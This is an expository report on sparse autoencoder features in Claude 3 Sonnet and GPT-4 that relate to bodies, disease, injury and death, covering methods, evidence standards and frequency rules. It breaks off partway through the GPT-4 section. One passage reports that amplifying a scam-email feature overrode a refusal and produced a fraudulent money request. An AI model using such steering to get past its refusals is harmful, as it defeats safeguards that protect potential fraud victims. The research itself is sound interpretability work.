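# Sparse autoencoder features for human bodies, injury, illness and death

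## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how to test one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its training material includes a lot of text about human bodies, from anatomy textbooks and case reports to war novels and obituaries. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, with two layers, that splits the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. Since 2023 researchers have published features from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a fair number of these features concern anatomy, disease, injury and death. They offer one way to find out whether the model learned a general idea of a person who can be hurt or something closer to a list of words.

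The difference matters because people ask chatbots about drug doses and chest pain, and developers train the models to refuse requests that would get somebody injured. If a model's representation of injury depends on words such as "wound" and "bleeding", the model may miss a danger that a user describes in less common terms. But having the concept does not determine how the model behaves. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Likewise, a model could use a "wound" feature to give first aid advice or to write a thriller.

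### From neurons to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer reads from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Templeton and colleagues examined the residual stream halfway through the model, where it holds the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

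Inspecting neurons, the single units inside a layer, one by one works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's main explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own combination of neurons and only a few concepts are present at a time. Each combination amounts to a direction in the space of activations. Most sentences have nothing to do with kidneys, so a kidney direction can overlap slightly with many others without interfering much.

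They also give a reason, unrelated to crowding, why a neuron might have two meanings. A model with a single on/off neuron might see four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron with two meanings.

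A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in activation space instead of neurons. Each feature is one unit of the autoencoder and has its own direction. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. Features generally don't correspond to single neurons. For 82 percent of the features the team checked in its smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

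### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for the activation at one token. The encoder gives each feature i a strength fᵢ, which papers also call the feature's activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant c:

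x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + f₃(x) d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ( f₁(x) ‖d₁‖ + f₂(x) ‖d₂‖ + … )

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

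As an example with invented values, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (2.6, 0.8), and the dictionary has three features, with every offset and the constant c set to zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights w | Direction d | Strength on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| wound | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0 |
| hospital | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| battery | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2.6, so 0 |

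The decoder computes 2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is exactly x. A human reader can now interpret the activation as strongly "wound" and somewhat "hospital". Three concepts fit into two numbers because they rarely occur together. In a sentence about a burn from a leaking battery, the "wound" and "battery" directions would cancel. Real activations have far more numbers, so the directions can be close to perpendicular.

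The penalty also causes training to understate the strength of every feature a little, a problem known as shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the perfect reconstruction has no squared error and a penalty of 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60. If the strength of "wound" drops to 1.9, the squared error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.58, so the total falls to 0.59.

Published dictionaries keep their features sparse in different ways. Anthropic used the L1 penalty in the formula above for Claude 3 Sonnet. This penalty increases with the total strength of the active features. TopK keeps the k strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Llama Scope* (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves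 those above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Google's Gemma 2.

All of these methods discard some information. With TopK and k = 1, the example above would keep "wound" and lose "hospital", although the activation contains both. A specialized feature in the dictionary, such as one for gunshot wounds, may also take over cases that a general "wound" feature should cover, which researchers call absorption. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, reject the inference that information is absent because a feature is inactive. If a "death" feature is inactive on a passage about a funeral, that is weak evidence that the model has failed to represent the death.

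### Labels and top examples

Training produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers run a large sample of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and another language model then proposes a label. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a basic recipe in which the labeling model receives passages with high strength and passages with low strength and has to state what the high ones share. A language model can then mark whether new passages contain that concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks agree with the feature's actual strengths. Websites such as Neuronpedia publish the results as browsable catalogs.

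Labels can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" got a high score for this feature.

Even an accurate label describes only what turns the feature on. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most features in its models, which had learned small artificial languages, had no causal effect on the computation. Those were toy models, so the result is weak evidence about the proportion in a large one, but it shows that a consistent list of examples is not enough to establish that a feature has a function.

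*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that in Gemma 2, the tokens that activate a feature can differ widely from the tokens it promotes. The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of two model sizes and gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favors as output. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on that list. The output score measures how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list becomes when the researchers turn the feature up on a neutral prompt.

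Features rarely scored high on both input and output. One early-layer feature responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82) but had almost no effect on output until the researchers amplified it so much that the model kept repeating "school". A late-layer feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". Anyone searching for body features by the tokens that activate them would have missed this feature.

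A full description of a feature may need to cover what activates it, how it affects the model's output, and how the two are connected. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes this kind of description and gives the example of a feature that responds to cats and, when amplified, pushes the model toward affectionate language. A feature that responds to injuries could similarly promote sympathy, medical advice, or gore. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) builds labels from a feature's effects on output and reports that they substantially improve labeling based on activating text alone. Most published labels for bodies and injuries are still based on the text that activates the feature.

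### Steering and attribution

To find out what a feature does, researchers force it to a chosen strength while the model runs, which is called steering, and see what changes. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the unchanged error back, and ran the later layers on the result. In the toy example, setting "wound" to zero changes (2.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.8), which contains only "hospital".

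The best-known example in "Scaling Monosemanticity" is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting it to ten times its highest natural strength made Claude identify itself as the bridge. The paper reports that interesting effects typically needed strengths outside the natural range, but that around a hundred times the maximum produced nonsense.

Intervening on a feature gives stronger evidence than a list of passages, but it can still mislead. An activation that never occurs naturally may produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an example in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that was dormant before the edit. An intervention can also miss a feature that the model does use, because if two pathways do the same job, removing a feature from one of them changes nothing.

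Attribution estimates how much a feature, at its natural strength, contributed to a particular output. It uses the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens. The gradient of that difference is how quickly it changes as each number in the activation rises. A feature's attribution is its strength times the dot product of its direction with the gradient. Suppose that, in the toy example, the candidates are "ward" and "beach" and the gradient is (0.1, 0.8). Then "wound" gets 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2, while "hospital" gets 1.0 × (0.06 + 0.64) = 0.7, so "hospital" contributed more even though it was the weaker feature.

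Ablation checks attribution estimates directly by setting the feature to zero and running the model again. Across two prompts that Templeton and colleagues analyzed in full, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for activation strength. For one prompt, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten that mattered most under ablation, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was one of the five most important for the answer "Sacramento" but ranked 70th by activation strength. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts are a small sample. Still, the low correlation for activation strength is a good reason to distrust any argument of the form "the death feature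 was very active, so the model was thinking about death".

Lamsiyah and colleagues use these concerns to grade evidence about features on a scale. Selected examples that fit a label are weak evidence for what a feature means. Correctly predicting which unseen passages activate the feature and which don't is moderate evidence, and tests with deliberately hard negatives provide stronger evidence. For a claim that the model uses a feature in some computation, coactivation is weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. The evidence for most published features for bodies and death is near the bottom of this scale.

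Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts that researchers had named in advance. In one, a classifier trained on autoencoder features failed to outperform a classifier trained on the raw activations, across 113 tasks. They argue that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to ask about, which seems right for this subject. A classifier is the better choice for a researcher who only wants to know whether an activation contains the information "someone is injured". A sparse autoencoder is useful for finding out which categories of injury, illness and dying emerged from training.

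### Testing whether a feature is abstract or multimodal

In the rest of this report, a feature is abstract if it fires across different wordings and languages, and on both concrete cases and general discussion, but not on other senses of the word. An abstract death feature should fire on "she passed away on Tuesday", the same sentence in Korean, a scene of a drowning and an essay on mortality. It should not fire on a dead battery or a dead language. This last requirement is especially important because a feature that only tracks the word "dead" can pass many of the other tests. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) bases its evaluation on words with several senses.

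The best model for such a test is Templeton and colleagues' work on a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It might have been a feature for Python, or for typos. But it also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, and it did not fire on typos in English prose. It fired on division by zero too, which involves no misspelling. They then steered the model by changing the feature's strength. Turning it up on correct code made the model invent an error message, and turning it down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. Each step ruled out a simpler explanation. Few features for injury or illness have been tested this thoroughly.

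One test of a feature is whether it is specific, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature fires. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for text unrelated to the label to 3 for text that the feature identified cleanly. Strong activations scored well and weak ones scored lower. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. If a feature labeled "death" fires on "dead battery", a weak activation is therefore less evidence against the label than a strong one.

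Sensitivity is the reverse test of whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. The team found it much harder to measure. As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average strength of any feature in every language.

A feature is multimodal if it responds to the same concept in text and in images. This is a demanding test for Claude 3 Sonnet's features, because the autoencoder was trained only on text. Some features fire on almost any picture, so Templeton and colleagues discarded those that also fired on an unrelated image, a photograph of Taylor Swift. They picked their images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. If a "wound" feature fires on a photograph of a cut arm, it may be responding to the arm rather than the cut, so the test also needs a photograph of a healthy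 arm.

### Three grades of link to a person

Most injuries described in text happen to somebody. A link between a feature for a condition and a feature for a person can be interpreted as any of three claims, which vary widely in strength.

The weakest connection between two features is that they are active together. "Alice bandaged Bob's arm" and "Bob bandaged Alice's arm" contain the same people and the same injury, so the list of active features could be identical for both. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) addresses this problem in studying false alarms about workers being struck by machinery. A feature can detect both a worker and an excavator without detecting that one is about to hit the other. The paper therefore trains sparse autoencoders on a model that processes images and text, and ranks features separately for the worker, the excavator and the relation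 between them.

The middle grade is a causal link, where changing one feature changes the other or changes what the model outputs about the person. If a researcher sets a feature for a particular boxer to zero and a brain-injury feature in a later layer weakens, the model was using the first feature to produce the second. But the link could reflect a general association between boxers and brain injuries, without the model representing who was hurt in this text.

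The strongest grade is binding, where the model represents a property as belonging to a particular person in the context. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model tags each person and that person's country with a shared "binding ID" and answers by matching IDs. In the activations, the ID is a vector added to the vector for the name or the country.

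The researchers estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the countries without changing the countries themselves. In Meta's LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99, as the theory predicts, and using random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect. The recovery after both swaps is hard to explain if the intervention merely damaged the model.

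The method applies directly to injuries. If a text says that Alice has a broken wrist and Bob has a burn, exchanging the tags should make the model report that Bob has the broken wrist. Later work uses the same basic idea. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes exchanging activations between paired texts as the standard tool for studying binding. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) intervenes where the question names a person. It subtracts the average vector for one tag, adds the average for the other, and counts a "flip" when the model gives the other person's property. It estimates the vectors on half of the names and tests them on the rest, so memorized facts about particular names cannot produce the result.

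*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that models store binding in a small shared subspace as a pair of index numbers, one for the person's place in the order of mention and one for the type of relation, without encoding the words themselves. If so, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might have separate features for Alice and for a broken wrist but no feature for Alice's broken wrist, so searching its labels would not show whose wrist was broken.

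## Disease, immunity and harm features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Anthropic published the first large catalog of features from a commercial chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model it had released that March. Anthropic described the work as the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. Templeton and colleagues posted the paper again as a preprint in May 2026, but the results date from 2024 and concern a model that Anthropic has long since replaced. The paper uses disease and injury as examples in discussing other topics, such as how features cluster and which ones might matter for safety, and has no chapter on the human body.

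### Three dictionaries from one layer

The team trained three autoencoders of different sizes on activations from the middle of the model. Each feature's name gives its autoencoder and then its number, so 1M/533737 is feature 533,737 in the smallest autoencoder. A feature counted as dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live, roughly |
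|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the dead features may be rare. Suppose a feature responds to a single disease that is mentioned once in every 50 million tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens has about an 80 percent chance of containing no mention of it, and the feature would then count as dead. But rarity can hardly account for most of the 22 million dead features in the 34M dictionary. Templeton and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the number.

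On average, fewer than 300 features in each dictionary were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving as much as 35 percent unexplained. The unexplained part could include medical information that no feature in the catalog would reveal.

Anthropic trained the dictionaries on text that resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data and included none of the user-assistant conversations it used to finetune the model. The dictionaries therefore learned about illness from ordinary documents, without examples of a user telling a chatbot about chest pain. The top examples in the catalog come from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and also lack such conversations.

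### The neighborhood of the immunology feature

To find related features, the team compared their directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling each to length one. It equals 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the toy dictionary of the previous section, "wound" at (1, 0) and "hospital" at (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The team picked a few features of interest, gathered their nearest neighbors from all three dictionaries and drew each neighborhood as a flat map.

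One of the maps centers on an immunology feature, 1M/533737. A cluster near the top covers people with weakened immune systems, immune suppression, and diseases that impair immunity. Features below and to the left of it cover specific illnesses, including colds, flu and respiratory illness in general, then the immune response, and then the organ systems involved in it. Features below and to the right cover smaller parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins (antibodies), and then techniques such as vaccines. A cluster at the bottom, well away from the rest, covers immunity in the legal and social sense.

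The legal cluster suggests that the dictionaries have separate features for the immunity of a vaccinated child and the immunity of a diplomat. Even so, the directions of the legal features are closer to immunology than those of most other features. The shared word "immunity" could explain this, or a shared abstract idea of protection could. A feature for being exempt from jury duty would help distinguish these explanations, because passages about exemption seldom use the word "immunity". If its direction were as close to immunology as that of diplomatic immunity, the shared idea would be the better explanation.

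If a feature adds 10 units along its own direction, it also adds 6 units along the direction of a neighbor with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Any later part of the model that reads the neighbor's direction will therefore pick up some of the first feature. Templeton and colleagues also found that distance between directions roughly tracked distance in meaning. The Alcatraz feature was near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Lake Tahoe was farther away, and the Isle of Skye was farther still.

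Such a map compares only the directions of features, so it doesn't show which features are active together. Features for flu and colds could have similar directions even though a passage about flu may never mention colds, and features for transplants and surgeons could often be active together and still have perpendicular directions. Closeness on the map also doesn't show that the model uses one feature to compute another. Steering or attribution would be needed to find out whether the feature for weakened immunity plays any part when the model warns a transplant patient about the flu. Because the map doesn't include the text, it cannot show which patient in a passage has the weakened immune system, or whether 1M/533737 stays at zero on "diplomatic immunity".

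Flattening thousands of dimensions into two can push similar features apart and put unrelated ones side by side. The cosine similarities are therefore more trustworthy than the map. The neighbors also come from three dictionaries, so one concept can appear on the map several times, and the number of dots for respiratory illness is a poor measure of how finely the model distinguishes respiratory illnesses. The neighborhood around a feature for inner conflict was less orderly, with regions that had different themes but no clean clusters.

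### A feature for the study of the brain

Templeton and colleagues labeled feature 34M/9493533, from the 34M dictionary, "Brain sciences". In one of the top examples they print, someone enjoys neuroscience books that change how they think about perception. Another person wonders whether to study neuroscience or some other field to learn about cognition, and a third recommends *Consciousness and the Social Brain*, by Michael Graziano. None of these passages describes someone who has had a stroke or concussion. The feature also responds to cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy.

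The label is accurate, but the feature is closer to one for reading material about the brain than one for an organ that can bleed or swell. Anyone searching a catalog for the word "brain" could easily confuse the two. The immunology feature may also respond to the academic subject, to the condition of a patient's immune system, or to both. Anthropic gives immunology as an example of a scientific field that has features, but this feature's neighbors include patients and diseases as well as laboratory techniques, so the map doesn't show which interpretation is right.

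"Brain sciences" was one of the four features whose specificity the team measured, and its strong activations fit the label well. In July 2024 the team also tried to measure the sensitivity of all four features, in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the concept's feature fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give a useful result.

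The researchers concluded that the remaining three features, including "Brain sciences", didn't match their labels perfectly. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but they were unsure whether this explained all the gaps. They ask readers to treat these results like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Even so, the possibility that a topic is spread across several features is another reason, besides absorption, not to infer much from a single inactive "illness" feature.

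In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic on an online forum argues that labeling a feature by its top examples describes only the extreme end of what it responds to. Water is associated with drowning in extreme cases, but that alone would be a poor description of water. The critic suggests that the catalog should state what share of a feature's activations falls into each range of strength.

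Examining weak activations as well as strong ones would be especially useful for injury and death features, because the most extreme passages about an ordinary subject are often those in which somebody gets hurt. A feature labeled "drowning" might activate mostly on text about swimming lessons. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. This is a good reason to examine strong activations first, but it doesn't show that the label also describes the weak ones.

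### Bodily harm on the safety list

The paper's appendix lists 90 features that might matter for safety, under eleven headings ranging from software exploits to politics. Claude wrote most of the labels, and the researchers wrote some by hand. The following entries relate most closely to bodily harm.

| Feature | Label, shortened | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/27803518 | Violence, malice, extremism, hatred and threats | Toxicity, hate, and abuse |
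| 1M/954062 | Harm and abuse, such as harm from drugs, card theft and the sexual exploitation of children | Power-seeking behavior |
| 34M/6799349 | Violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content | Dangerous or criminal behavior |
| 34M/24325130 | Smallpox, a contagious and often fatal disease | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |
| 34M/11862209 | Rapidly spreading disasters and epidemics | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |
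| 34M/5454502 | Hazardous materials and toxic substances | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |
| 34M/29459261 | Nerve agents and other chemical weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks |

Judging by their labels, most of these features concern sources of danger or kinds of wrongdoing, and few concern what happens to the victim. The broadest ones mix bodily harm with other offenses. For example, 1M/954062 groups credit card theft with sexual abuse. The smallpox feature is the only entry in the table about a specific disease, and it is listed because smallpox could be a weapon, although its label describes an illness and its history. The epidemics feature seems to be about things that spread quickly, so it might respond as readily to a wildfire as to cholera.

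The headings don't help much in understanding the features. "Harm and abuse" is listed under power-seeking for no obvious reason, alongside traps, political revolution and plots to take over the world. The researchers chose the headings to organize the list, so the headings aren't evidence that the model connects abuse with a desire for power.

No heading in the list covers injury, pain or dying. This doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for them, because the researchers chose the entries for their relevance to safety. The list also omits the immunology feature, "Brain sciences" and a sadness feature described in the paper, 1M/781220, whose top examples include a woman who has just lost her husband.

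### The feature behind "cannot"

Some causal evidence links one harm feature to refusals. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a request for instructions on making methamphetamine, followed by "I" as the first word of the reply. The model's likely next word was "cannot", the start of a refusal. They calculated the attribution of every active feature to that word, and the highest value belonged to a general harm feature that is active on text about drugs, credit card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

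The researchers didn't link to this feature's examples because they found the content too unpleasant, and they didn't give its number. The description is a lot like that of 1M/954062, as both include drugs, card theft and abuse, but the researchers don't say they are the same feature.

This is better evidence than a list of top examples, but it concerns a single word in reply to a single prompt, and the paper reports no ablation testing whether the refusal disappears without the feature. The team did show that intervening on a different feature can override a refusal. Claude 3 Sonnet normally declined to write an email asking someone for money, but with a scam email feature set to ten times its maximum strength, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000.

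The refusal result doesn't show that the model represented anyone getting hurt. Methamphetamine damages the people who take it, but making it is also a crime, and a feature that covers both violence and card theft could be responding to the crime. It would help to test one request that is illegal but physically harmless, such as forging a parking permit, and another that is legal but physically dangerous, such as planning to go two weeks without water. If the harm feature promoted "cannot" for the first request but not the second, "wrongdoing" would be a better label than "harm".

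### Feature splitting

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a large one, which researchers call feature splitting. The new features have directions close to the original's, but each covers a narrower concept. In the clearest example from Templeton and colleagues, San Francisco has one feature in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M, and eleven in the 34M.

The safety list contains what looks like a medical case of feature splitting, although the team didn't trace it. The 1M dictionary has one entry for biological weapons, 1M/814830, while the 34M dictionary has four with very similar labels, one of which specifies terrorist groups. Two more 34M entries, with nearly interchangeable labels, concern engineering viruses to spread more easily or do more damage. The features presumably differ, since each has its own direction in the autoencoder, but the short labels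 don't capture how.

Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. Near the San Francisco features, the team found a group of earthquake features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries, but nothing in the 1M dictionary seemed related.

Because of splitting, the number of features for a subject is an unreliable measure of how much information the model has about it. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so finding eleven features for San Francisco instead of one doesn't mean that the model has eleven times as much information about the city. Similarly, if one dictionary has a single "cancer" feature and another has features for breast cancer, chemotherapy and remission, the difference may come entirely from dictionary size. A search for a general "injury" feature could even fail in the larger dictionary if it has separate features for burns, fractures and bites instead.

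### How common a disease must be to get its own feature

The team also looked for a rule that predicts which concepts get a feature, starting with a coverage test. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. The model then wrote a label for each feature, and a human rater decided whether any label singled out the concept. A label for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would barely pass, while one for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail.

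"Scaling Monosemanticity" applied a version of this test to chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. It compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Concepts with common names almost always had features, and those with very rare names almost never did. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar in all four categories, and it fell as the dictionaries grew.

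If p is the concept's frequency, in mentions per token, and N is the number of live features, the rule is roughly that a concept has even odds when

p × N ≈ 1

The measured threshold was slightly below 1. When the team plotted the odds against p × N instead of p, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, a pattern in which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. Suppose a dictionary with N live features has one for each of the N most common concepts, and the nth most common concept has frequency c/n for some constant c. The rarest concept with a feature then has frequency c/N, which matches the observed threshold if c is a little under 1. The argument is idealized, since feature splitting gives some concepts many features.

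With 12 million live features, the threshold is about one mention in 12 million tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that a common disease such as flu comes up once in every 100,000 tokens. Then p × N is 12,000,000 / 100,000 = 120, and flu almost certainly has its own feature. Even for the 1M dictionary, p × N would be about 10. For a rare disease that comes up once in a billion tokens, p × N is 0.012, so a dedicated feature is very unlikely. A dictionary would need around a billion live features to give that disease an even chance of having one.

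Real counts make the picture stranger. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated how many documents in open training collections use a given piece of medical shorthand in its medical sense. They searched for the shorthand, had GPT-4o check samples of up to 500 of the documents, and scaled up the share that passed. One of the collections, Dolma, has 2.3 trillion tokens. Treating each document as one mention gives these values:

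| Shorthand | Condition | Documents in Dolma | Tokens per document | p × N for N = 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 11 million | 1.07 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 21 million | 0.58 |
| DLP | dyslipidemia | 486 | 4.7 billion | 0.0025 |

"GBM" falls almost exactly at the threshold, while "DLP" would need a dictionary with nearly five billion live features. Yet glioblastoma is an uncommon brain cancer, and dyslipidemia, an unhealthy level of fats in the blood, is very common. In the hospital discharge notes that Jia and colleagues used for comparison, "DLP" appeared 2,821 times and "GBM" 1,824 times. The rule depends on how often people write about a condition in the kind of text that ends up in training data, and only indirectly on how many people have it.

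These figures are rough. A document can use an abbreviation many times, and most writers spell the disease out, so the conditions come up more often than their abbreviations. Dolma is also different from the text Anthropic used, and none of the four categories behind the rule was medical. The team chose names with few other meanings, and even then their search counted the verb "lead" as the metal. Disease names such as "cold" and "shock" would produce many more false matches.

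The rule still helps in thinking about the gaps in the safety list. Words such as "pain", "blood" and "died" surely appear far more than once in 12 million tokens. If the rule holds for them, the 34M dictionary should contain features for pain, bleeding and death, probably several of each, even though the list has no heading for them. But the rule was fitted to elements and vegetables, so the features would still have to be found and tested.

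The autoencoders learned from a mixture of text very similar to the model's own training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two determined the exposure threshold for a disease. If it was the autoencoders' data, training a new dictionary on medical records would reveal more disease features without any change in the model. A catalog with few diseases might therefore reflect the autoencoder's training data more than the model's medical knowledge.

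### Missing features and missing knowledge

In the 34M dictionary, the team found features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked and could name tens of individual streets in many of them.

One explanation is that features can work in combination. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for a progressive brain disorder and for a tremor at rest could largely specify Parkinson's disease. A search of the catalog for "Parkinson's" would then find nothing, even though the information was present in the activations. The coverage test could also miss a feature that does exist, because it considers only the five most active features on one token, and a borough's own feature could have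 ranked sixth.

Other concepts may have features that are too rare for any of these dictionaries to pick up. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research there, calls these features a kind of dark matter. The update puts the size of the dictionary at 13 million features. Some of them represented San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood contains at least a hundred such places, giving each place its own feature would take at least a hundred times as many features. Medicine likewise has thousands of rare syndromes, drug interactions and gene variants that few documents mention. Olah thinks features below some level of rarity may be practically impossible to extract without major advances in method.

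Jia and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, on 100 pieces of shorthand from hospital notes, with as little context as possible, and it interpreted 96 percent correctly. Some of the shorthand is very rare outside hospitals. An estimated 12 documents in Dolma use "AVSS" to mean that a patient has no fever and stable vital signs. The researchers give counts for ten examples, and seven of them appear in fewer than 1,300 documents each. The model made only four mistakes, so it must have interpreted at least three of those seven correctly. By the frequency rule, a dictionary would need more than a billion live features to have one for any of the seven. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's training data may include more hospital shorthand than Dolma does, and a model can sometimes guess an abbreviation from its letters.

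Rarity affects a model's knowledge as well as its features. Jia and colleagues found that the models with public training data were more accurate on shorthand that appeared more often in that data. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma, got only 54 percent of the 100 questions right. A model is therefore somewhat more likely than average to know little about a disease for which it has no feature, but asking the model is a far better way to find out.

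## What OpenAI's GPT-4 features show about bodies and health

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic published its features for Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI released a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, a 2023 model it has since replaced. About 7 percent of the features were dead, leaving roughly 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary. If the frequency rule from the previous section also holds for GPT-4, the dictionary should have features for all the common illnesses and many kinds of injury, but OpenAI published almost nothing about them. Its most useful evidence on health comes from a study it released a year later, in which researchers trained a model to give bad advice and looked at which features changed.

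### How OpenAI built and tested the dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so the main term in the loss is the squared error and training doesn't shrink the feature strengths.

Dead features are still a problem, because a feature that never ranks among the k strongest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training never improves it. To prevent this, the team started each feature with encoder weights that point the same way as its decoder direction, and added a small loss term that trains the strongest dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of the features died in the team's experiments.

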